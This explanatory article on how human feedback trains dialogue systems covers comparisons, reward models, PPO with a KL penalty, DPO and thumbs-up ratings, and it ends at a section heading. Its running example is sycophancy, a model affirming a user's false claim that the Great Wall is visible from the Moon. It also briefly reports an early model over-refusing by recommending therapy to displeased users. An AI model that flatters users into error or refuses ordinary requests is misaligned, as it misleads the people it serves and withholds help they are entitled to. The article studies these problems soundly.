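# How human feedback and correction train dialogue systems

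## What does a trainer's feedback consist of, and what does it change?

A dialogue system such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program that answers people in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a large neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of text, then shape its answers with feedback from people, who compare answers, approve or reject them, correct them and write rules for them. A *trainer* is anyone whose reaction to a model's answer is used to shape the model, whether a hired annotator or an ordinary user.

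The text that goes into the model is the *prompt*. In a dialogue it holds the whole conversation so far, not only the last message. The model produces its answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the text before computing the next, so the probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a product:

π(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The model's *policy*, π, gives each possible answer a probability based on the conversation so far. Feedback can change the system's answers by changing the text in the prompt or the weights, the billions of numbers in the network that determine these probabilities.

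### The order of training

Training usually runs in three stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a collection of text drawn largely from the internet. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the tokens of a text. This sum doesn't measure whether the model's output helps anyone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later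 stages, answered in two sentences that said who was president and when he served.

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the next-token training on a much smaller set of example answers, until the model produces answers of that kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early case. About 40 contractors were hired to write example answers, and OpenAI's GPT-3 was fine-tuned on answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. In the last stage, *feedback training*, the model writes the answers and people judge them. The contractors ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the *reward model*, was trained to predict their rankings. The reward model then scored new answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the first model to score higher. This produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According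 to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning trains the model token by token towards one particular answer, while feedback training works on whole answers and includes information about which sort of answer to avoid.

Supervised fine-tuning and feedback training take far less computing than pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day), supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and feedback training took 60. Yet the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

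Developers vary this process. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic left out the supervised stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, reports that developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference training and go straight to tasks whose results a program can check. The preferences don't have to come from people, either. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers of OLMo 3, an open model, used 125,000 pairs of answers ranked by a rule of thumb and another 125,000 ranked by a GPT model. Developers also seldom go through the three stages just once. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes feedback training in production as a continuing process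 in which developers keep renewing the preference data and the reward model.

### One request, two answers, five reactions

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon, and asks for a sentence about it for a talk. This familiar claim is false because the wall, though thousands of kilometres long, is only some metres wide, far too narrow to see from that distance.

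In answer A, the model praises the detail and writes the sentence the user wanted, "The Great Wall is so vast that you can see it from the Moon." This is a small case of sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who should be corrected. In answer B, the model tells the user that the claim is false and offers a true sentence instead, "The Great Wall runs for thousands of kilometres, yet nobody standing on the Moon could pick it out." The same model might give either answer. For illustration, suppose its policy gives answers like A a probability of 70 per cent and answers like B a probability of 20 per cent. A trainer who wants to reverse those odds can respond in several ways, and each gives the developer different data to train on.

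| Kind of feedback | What the trainer does | What the developer then has |
|---|---|---|
| Approval signal | Gives A a thumbs-down | The prompt, answer A and a negative mark |
| Preference comparison | Chooses B over A | The prompt, both answers and which one won |
| Edit | Rewrites A, taking out the Moon claim and putting in a true sentence | The prompt, A as it was and A as it should have been |
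| Correction in words | Writes "tell me when my premise is wrong" | The prompt, answer A and a remark about it |
| Written rule | Writes "if a request rests on a false claim, say so, then help with what the person is trying to do" | A sentence that belongs to no particular answer |

An *approval signal* is a verdict on a single answer, such as a thumbs up or down, or a rating. A *preference comparison* is a judgement that one answer is better than another to the same prompt. It can be correct even when both answers are bad. A *correction* is feedback that says or shows how an answer should have been different. It can be a comment or an *edit*, in which the trainer rewrites the answer directly. Writing a good answer from scratch, as the InstructGPT contractors did for supervised fine-tuning, is similar to editing, but it doesn't show what was wrong with a model's answer because the trainer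 isn't responding to one.

The distinction between a remark and a rule is less clear than the table makes it look. "Tell me when my premise is wrong" was a complaint about one answer, but its wording covers every false premise this user brings. The user didn't say whether it should also apply to answers to other people, and perhaps never considered it.

Developers often collect several kinds of feedback at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine answers to a prompt. The contractor rated each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it invented facts or gave harmful advice, and then ranked the whole set. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36. Written feedback takes longer to produce. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022),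 OpenAI paid contractors by the hour, partly to write deliberately misleading answers and then critiques explaining the flaw in each.

### A correction in the conversation and a correction in the weights

None of the five reactions changes the model's weights by itself. A correction given in a chat usually seems to work at once because it becomes part of the prompt. Suppose the user replies to answer A that the wall isn't visible from the Moon, and adds "tell me when my premise is wrong". The first answer came from π(y | x), and the next comes from π(y | x, A, correction). The model uses the same weights for both, but the second prompt is longer. The next answer will probably be true, and if the user then mentions that lightning never strikes the same place twice, the model may well flag that too.

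If the original user or a stranger makes the same request in a new conversation a minute later, the policy is unchanged and still has a 70 per cent probability of giving an answer like A.

To carry the correction into other conversations, the developer can train the model on it, which changes the weights. Alternatively, the system can store the remark and add it to later prompts, which leaves the weights unchanged and repeats the within-conversation effect each time. Ouyang and colleagues mention an early example from 2022, in which Madaan and colleagues improved GPT-3's performance by adding written human feedback to its prompts. A stored remark has an effect only when the system retrieves it and shows it to the model, while a change in the weights is present in every conversation, even where it is unwanted.

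How readily a model follows an instruction such as "tell me when my premise is wrong" for the rest of a chat still depends on its earlier training, including what its developers rewarded. Jiang and colleagues note that GPT-3 could already pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without further fine-tuning. Developers now also train models specifically to handle instructions given during a conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes conversations in which a simulated user gives an instruction, attaches a condition to it or later replaces it. The model being trained writes only the final answer. It receives a reward of 1 if another model, acting as judge, finds that the answer satisfies every instruction still in force, and 0 otherwise.

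### Who the trainers are and what they have been told

In the example, the trainer is the user, who knows what the talk is for, whereas a hired annotator has to guess. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors hadn't written the prompts they judged and couldn't see the context those prompts came from. The researchers chose the contractors with a screening test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledge that the model is fitted partly to their own preferences, because they settled the doubtful cases.

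One of their instructions fits the Great Wall request almost exactly. If a prompt asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should "refute the premise of the question" rather than say the matter is unclear. That wording comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, where truthfulness and harmlessness generally came before helpfulness. While producing the training data, the contractors put helpfulness first. B would probably do well under either order, because it contains a sentence the user can use. An answer that merely contradicted the user could easily beat A under the evaluation instructions but lose to it under the training ones.

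InstructGPT went along with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories. The order of priorities could explain this, but Ouyang and colleagues suspected it happened because few of their training prompts contained a false premise. They report no experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

Bai and colleagues gave much looser guidance. Their crowdworkers chatted with the model about whatever they liked and followed their own idea of what "helpful" meant. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links. A crowdworker who believes the story about the Moon will choose A in good faith. When the researchers judged a sample of the same pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time, compared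 with about 50 per cent for random choices. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

Expert knowledge is the obvious remedy for the problems with the dead links and the Moon, but the early projects used little of it. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip prompts beyond their expertise, which avoids bad labels but leaves the hard prompts unlabeled. Outsiders can't always find out what a model's trainers were told. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found a stated order of priorities for InstructGPT but no mention of one for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

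For Beam, Reflection's annotators rate answers on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone, and also compare each answer with a fixed alternative. Five people label each pair, and the label is the average of the three who agree most. Reflection collects these labels every two weeks on 200 to 300 prompts. By comparison, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks during its reinforcement learning. Reflection uses the human labels mainly to calibrate the models that do most of the judging, so a person's preference may affect the policy only through an AI judge adjusted to agree with human annotators.

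### From live reward to comparisons

The first agents of this kind learned from rewards that people gave while watching them. Jiang and colleagues start with Isbell's agent from the 2000s, which operated on an online social network and adjusted its behaviour to its users' rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes two later approaches that interpret such rewards differently. TAMER (2009) treats a person's reward as a measure of how good an action is in the long run. In COACH (2017), the reward measures how much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour, so an action that deserves praise when the agent is a beginner may deserve none once the agent does it routinely.

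Giving reward live takes a lot of people's time. In some of these experiments the agent learned only while a person was giving feedback, and an Atari game can take thousands of hours of play to learn. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) reduced the time needed by using people's judgements to train a predictor of reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, and said which clip was better, that the two were equal, or that they couldn't compare them. A typical judgement took three to five seconds. The predictor learned from these comparisons while the agent kept practising, with the predictor's scores as its reward. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot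 a backflip, a task with no obvious formula for reward. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some tasks and just as useful for learning what people wanted.

Over the next few years researchers applied the method to text, first to continue passages in a given style and to write summaries. By 2022 they had extended it to general assistants with InstructGPT, and that same year Bai and colleagues applied it to full dialogue. Their crowdworkers saw two replies at each turn and continued the conversation from the one they chose, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. In the final phase, which lasted about five weeks, the researchers retrained the model roughly weekly and gave each new version to the same crowdworkers. The name *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, came into use around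 this time. At first it meant learning from comparisons and rankings, but Kaufmann and colleagues now also include approval signals, corrections and remarks in ordinary language.

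## How do comparisons between answers change what a model says?

Developers usually train on preference comparisons with the method used for InstructGPT. They fit a reward model to the comparisons, then adjust the dialogue model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher on the reward model. A later method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Both methods assume the same formula for how people choose between answers, and in theory both lead to the same policy.

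### Collecting the comparisons

Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from people trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Ouyang and colleagues took no more than 200 prompts from any one user, and over 96 per cent of the data was in English. The contractors mainly ranked answers from the model after supervised fine-tuning. To find out whether the result suited only the people who had trained it, the researchers hired a second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 73 per cent among the screened contractors, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened contractors did.

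Bai and colleagues let their crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred one reply to the other. They discarded the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, so a mild preference had the same effect on training as a strong one. They chose their regular crowdworkers for writing ability and didn't filter them by how often they agreed with anyone else, which may help explain why the crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only 63 per cent of the time.

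Bai and colleagues also collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness (about 118,000 comparisons), crowdworkers picked the better reply. For harmlessness (about 44,000), crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* reply, which training treated as the worse one. A comparison can only teach the difference between the answers shown, and because the conversation continued from the harmful reply, the data rarely showed a good way to handle a harmful request after the first turn. Some early versions of the model recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because a flat refusal is enough to beat a harmful reply, and their comparisons contained little that would beat a refusal.

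Some of the disagreement between trainers seems to be error, since pooling and discussing judgements evidently reduce it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from OpenAI's earlier project on summaries, reports that single labellers agreed with the researchers 72 per cent of the time on a subset of the data, while the majority choice of three labellers agreed with them 77 per cent of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65 per cent of the hardest pairs and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent of pairs they had discussed together. Some of the agreement after discussion may have come from persuasion rather than from correcting errors.

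Graders still disagree, even when labelling is better organised. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple's graders differed on 20 to 30 per cent of the preference data, usually where the prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major papers on the method, which found that most did not report agreement statistics.

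Developers now often buy comparisons from specialist companies. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. The data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the buyer may discard much of the early material while the two sides settle the instructions. Timing matters because the answers should come from the model in training or a closely related one. Each model writes in its own way, so comparisons between another model's answers are less relevant to the choices this one will face.

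### Turning choices into scores

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. The new model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, *r*. It can be much smaller than the model it helps to train. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion weights even for the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT, partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

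To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, it gives each item a positive strength and makes an item's chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score (e is about 2.718), the formula becomes:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r_B) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)] = sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

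where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 point for B gives 73 per cent.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For each comparison the quantity to reduce, the *loss*, is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser)

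with natural logarithms, as throughout this section. Take the request about the Great Wall of China from the previous section, where answer A repeats the false claim about the Moon and answer B corrects it. Suppose the reward model scores B higher than A.

| B's lead over A | Predicted share choosing B | Loss if the trainer chose B | Loss if the trainer chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
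| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If every trainer chose B, the loss would keep falling as B's lead over A grew. When trainers disagree, the loss rises again once the lead predicts more agreement than there is. If 73 per cent choose B and 27 per cent choose A, the average loss is 0.69 for a lead of 0, 0.58 for a lead of 1 and 0.67 for a lead of 2. The loss is lowest at a lead of 1, which predicts the actual split.

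The lead measures how reliably trainers choose one answer over the other, which can differ from how much better that answer is. If 99 per cent of trainers would pick the version of a sentence without a misplaced comma, that version leads by 4.6. If a quarter of trainers miss a serious falsehood and pick the answer containing it, the truthful answer leads by only 1.1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes more generally that a pairwise comparison may hide the intensity of a preference.

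The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 0 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 100 and 101, and no number of comparisons could show which pair is right. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So comparing A with B can't show whether either answer is good, or whether B is better than an answer to a different question. Developers have to choose the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers the contractors had written averaged 0.

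The formula also requires preferences to be consistent. If B scores 1 point higher than A, and a third answer, C, scores 1 point higher than B, then C scores 2 points higher than A, and the formula predicts that 88 per cent of trainers prefer C to A. If most trainers preferred B to A and C to B, but A to C, no set of scores could reproduce their choices.

To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6 per cent, close to the rate at which one contractor agreed with another. When a contractor ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the pairs. Shuffling the pairs from all prompts together made the reward model overfit, meaning that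 it learned peculiarities of the training data that didn't carry over to new comparisons. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together solved the problem.

Bai and colleagues checked whether reward model scores predicted how often people chose each answer, as well as which answer they preferred. On helpfulness data, the predicted shares closely matched the actual ones. Accuracy declined as the answers improved, because two good answers are harder to tell apart. Their last reward model matched the crowdworkers' choice in 74 per cent of comparisons between answers from the earliest model, and in 67 per cent of comparisons between answers from later versions trained with feedback.

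### Using the scores to train the policy

Once a reward model exists, training no longer needs a person at every step. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their earlier data and 369,000 that a language model wrote to imitate the crowdworkers' questions.

In each round, the policy produces answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights slightly to raise the average score. For one prompt, that average is:

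J = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y)

where the sum runs over every possible answer. Nobody could list them all. But the *gradient* of J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest, can be estimated from a sample. A change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so the gradient is an average over answers drawn from the policy itself:

gradient of J = average of [r(x, y) − b] × gradient of log π(y | x)

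*Policy-gradient* training works by making each sampled answer more probable if its score is above the baseline, *b*, and less probable if its score is below it.

Suppose the model can give only two answers to the Great Wall request, A with a probability of 80 per cent and B with 20 per cent. If A scores 0 and B scores 1, the average score is 0.2, which serves as the baseline. In ten typical samples, A appears eight times, and each appearance lowers its probability with a weight of 0.2. B appears twice, and each appearance raises its probability with a weight of 0.8, so the better answer has a large effect when it appears, even though it is rare.

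Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but it makes the estimate much less noisy. Without a baseline, if A scored 10 and B scored 11, every sampled answer would be pushed strongly upwards. A would receive most of the pushes because it appears most often, and B's slight advantage would show only over a great many samples. Ouyang and colleagues had a second network estimate the baseline for each prompt. Another method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and uses their average score as the baseline.

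The score applies to the whole answer. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a below-average score for A lowers the probability of "The Great Wall" as well as "you can see it from the Moon". Since B also begins with "The Great Wall", the changes to the probability of those words partly cancel over many samples, while the words about seeing it from the Moon appear only in the losing answer. Repeated training can therefore make the false claim less likely without any record of which words the trainers objected to.

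Both 2022 projects used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can move the probabilities. A separate restraint applies to the whole of training. Developers keep a copy of the model from before feedback training, the *reference model*, and subtract a cost from each score:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The average of that logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. The deduction is therefore called the *KL penalty*, and β sets its weight. An answer that has become twice as probable as it was in the reference model loses 0.69β from its score, and one that has become less probable gains a little. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained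 on. When the answers move farther from that text, the score may keep rising after their real quality has stopped improving, which is called overoptimisation.

Feedback training made InstructGPT worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing in some ordinary next-token training on pretraining text. The contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT invented information in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

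### The policy that training aims at

With the KL penalty in place, it is possible to work out which policy would score best. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is:

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r / β) and dividing by whatever total, Z, makes the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the first expression gives:

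β log Z − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore π*. Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation and note that the result was already known from earlier work.

In the example, the reference model gives A a probability of 80 per cent and B 20 per cent. If B scores 1 point higher than A, 73 per cent of trainers prefer B. With β set to 1, B's 20 is multiplied by 2.72 to give 54, while A's 80 stays the same. The total is now 134, so B's probability rises to 40 per cent.

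The best policy gives B 40 per cent of the time, which has a better net result than either extreme. Its average score is 0.400 and its penalty is 0.105, which leaves 0.295. A policy that doesn't change at all has an average score of 0.20 and no penalty. One that always gives B has a score of 1 but a penalty of 1.61, which leaves −0.61. With B at 40 per cent, the adjusted scores of A and B are equal, so neither answer is above the average and training stops pushing the policy towards either one.

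A smaller β makes the penalty cheaper and the shift larger:

| Preferred by 73% of trainers | β | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | – | 80% | 20% |
| B | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| B | 0.5 | 35% | 65% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| A | 1 | 92% | 8% |
| A | 0.5 | 97% | 3% |
| A | 0.1 | 99.999% | 0.001% |

The same majority of trainers has quite different effects depending on what the model did before. When β is 1, the model still gives the false answer most of the time, even though nearly three-quarters of trainers prefer the true one.

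Because the formula multiplies the reference probabilities, an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score. An answer with a probability of one in a million rises only to about seven in a million when it scores one point higher than the others and β is 0.5. On this account, feedback training mostly changes how often a model gives answers it could already give. Bai and colleagues asked whether their training taught new skills or concentrated the model on part of its existing behaviour. They found that for much of training the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They would expect this pattern from small changes to the original policy, but they offered the connection as a conjecture.

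### From a majority to near-unanimity

A 73 per cent majority for answer A produces a model that gives A 97 per cent of the time at a β of 0.5. The reference model's own leaning towards A accounts for part of this. The rest comes from β, as the odds of one answer against the other show:

odds in the new policy = odds in the reference model × (odds among trainers)^(1/β)

A β of 0.5 squares the trainers' odds of preferring one answer to another, and a β of 0.1 raises them to the tenth power. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80 per cent of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model gives both equal probability, the best policy at a β of 0.1 gives the preferred answer 99.9999 per cent of the time.

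Even a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly wouldn't prevent this distortion, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, *preference collapse*. Removing the KL penalty makes the distortion worse, because the best policy is then to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if only 51 per cent of people prefer it.

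Real training may stop well short of the best policy. Bai and colleagues set β to just 0.001, at which the formula would multiply B's odds by e to the power of 1,000 for a lead of one point. The actual change was far smaller. The KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than a tenth of a point, and Bai and colleagues thought it might have been unnecessary. The amount of training must have been the main limit on the change in their case. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the distortion, and believe that OpenAI has done so, but point out that the policy is still moving toward the same optimum.

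Models do lose some variety in practice. Slocum and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on Bai and colleagues' comparisons, then asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The stories kept repeating the same name, Dr. Amelia, and the same family relationship. To fix this, the researchers split the KL penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the policy close to the reference model, and weighted each separately. With a variety weight of 1, the policy uses the trainers' odds without raising them to a power. A weight between 1 and the usual setting worked best, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far.

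Whether a model's near-unanimity is a fault depends on why trainers disagree. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half of people believe a common misconception, nobody would want a model to assert it in half its answers. Slocum and colleagues concede that when disagreement is only random error, exaggerating the majority view works like taking a vote. But on a question such as how to reduce income inequality, the minority hasn't made a mistake, and a model that always gives the most popular answer misrepresents what people think.

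The Great Wall request has a correct answer, so if most trainers know it, it is good for the model to give that answer nearly every time. But if 73 per cent believe the story about the Moon, the same arithmetic almost eliminates the correct answer, which the other 27 per cent preferred. There is no way to tell from the comparisons alone whether the majority is right.

### Direct preference optimisation

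The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Given a policy and its reference model, one can calculate the scores for which that policy would be the best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z is very hard to compute, because it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for A and B, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining terms into the loss for reward models, with the policy in training, π, in the place of π*:

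loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)] )

This is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. Its loss uses the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to two answers already in the data, so it needs no separate reward model. At the start of training the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69, as it would be for a reward model that scores both answers equally. If B then rises from 20 to 65 per cent and A falls from 80 to 35, with β at 0.5, B's term is 0.59 and A's is −0.41. The difference is 1, which corresponds to a prediction that 73 per cent of trainers choose B. The policy now encodes the score difference that a reward model would have learned.

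Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update's weight is largest when the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the model ranks the preferred answer further above the other. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

DPO takes much less work than PPO. PPO training uses the policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually a baseline network, and the policy has to generate new answers throughout. DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed file of comparisons, and its loss takes only a few lines of code. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that DPO is much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

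Training with a separate reward model has two advantages over DPO in its basic form. First, the reward model scores the policy's latest answers during training. If the policy stops giving A and begins to flatter the user in some new way, the reward model might score the new answer low. Basic DPO doesn't evaluate the answers the policy writes during training. Second, basic DPO can't use unlabelled prompts, such as the many thousands on which Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues trained.

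The loss depends on the difference between two terms, so it can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the losing answer's probability falls faster. This is impossible in the two-answer example, but in a real model the lost probability can go to countless other answers that nobody has compared. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's implicit scores are unreliable for answers that the reference model hardly ever gives. Some later variants do without a reference model, and others average over several.

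Early evidence on quality favoured DPO, but it came from small models. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used models of up to 6 billion weights to summarise posts from the forum Reddit. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time. The test on dialogue was weaker because the researchers used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. They had tried an existing PPO model but found no prompt or sampling setting at which it beat Pythia-2.8B, a small model without feedback training. By 2024, Xiao and colleagues could cite several studies in which training with a reward model gave better results than DPO. One explanation was that a fixed set of comparisons becomes less relevant as the model being trained changes. Collecting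 new comparisons from the current model would address that, but would make DPO less simple.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also leads to near-unanimous answers, because it has the same best policy as training with a reward model and the KL penalty. Both methods raise the trainers' odds of preferring one answer over another to the same power.

### Comparisons beside checkable rewards and AI judges

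InstructGPT's reward came from one model of human preferences. Training reports from 2025 describe a mixture of reward sources. Apple used a reward model for general text prompts and many prompts with images, to improve helpfulness and instruction following. For mathematics, and for science questions with images, a program checked the answer against fixed rules. Apple reports significant gains from this stage of training, especially in human preference.

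*GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes feedback from rules, people and other models. To improve the model broadly, the developers used about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories. Annotators compared answers on qualities such as factual correctness, safety and instruction-following, and the developers trained a reward model on their choices. AI feedback provided more rewards on the same prompts. For training on complex instructions, the developers combined fixed rules with a reward model and a model that wrote critiques. For software tool calls with a clear correct procedure, rules alone determined the reward.

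The type of reward used for a task depends on whether a program can check the answer. A program can test a proof or a piece of code, but not the tone of a condolence letter. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that reward models trained on preferences apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can be opaque, while checkable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a program can verify. It also cites 2026 reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large developers now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading answers, along with judgements by models and checks by programs. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics as forms of reinforcement learning for language models. It notes that even a perfect check on correctness doesn't determine how much to reward style or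 length.

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data used to train the newest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 nobody had released an open model with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. For Reflection's Beam, human labels serve mainly to calibrate AI judges (see the previous section).

Human comparisons can also train the graders. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each prompt and another uses it to judge two answers. Training rewards both models when the verdict matches the recorded preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to long research reports. Annotators choose between two reports on the same question, and a model that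 writes rubrics earns a reward when its rubric ranks the chosen report higher. It also earns rewards for correct formatting and for a good mark from an AI judge, but only the first reward depends directly on a human choice. The finished rubrics are then used to grade another model's reports during its training, so the annotators' comparisons influence that model through written criteria.

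## What does approval or disapproval of a single answer teach?

A thumbs-up shows that someone approved of an answer, but not what they compared it with. In a preference comparison, the baseline is the other answer, whereas a trainer rating a single answer judges it against their own expectations, which vary from trainer to trainer.

In the Great Wall example, suppose again that the true answer, B, has a score of 1 and the false one, A, has a score of 0. Each trainer has a threshold, *t*, and gives a thumbs-up with probability sigmoid(*r* − *t*), where *r* is the answer's score. A lenient trainer's threshold is −1 and a strict trainer's is 2.

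| Trainer | Approves of A | Approves of B | Prefers B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Strict | 12% | 27% | 73% |

Both trainers see the same difference between the answers, so their thresholds for approval cancel out when they compare the two. The thresholds still affect separate verdicts. If lenient trainers happen to see A and strict ones see B, A gets a thumbs-up 73 per cent of the time and B 27 per cent, even though A is false and B is true. Easy questions can distort the verdicts in the same way, because people may approve of almost any answer to them.

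A developer could subtract each trainer's usual approval rate from their verdicts, or average the verdicts on several answers to the same prompt. But a user normally sees only one answer, and most users rate answers too rarely for their average to be reliable.

### Praise as a score or as a sign of improvement

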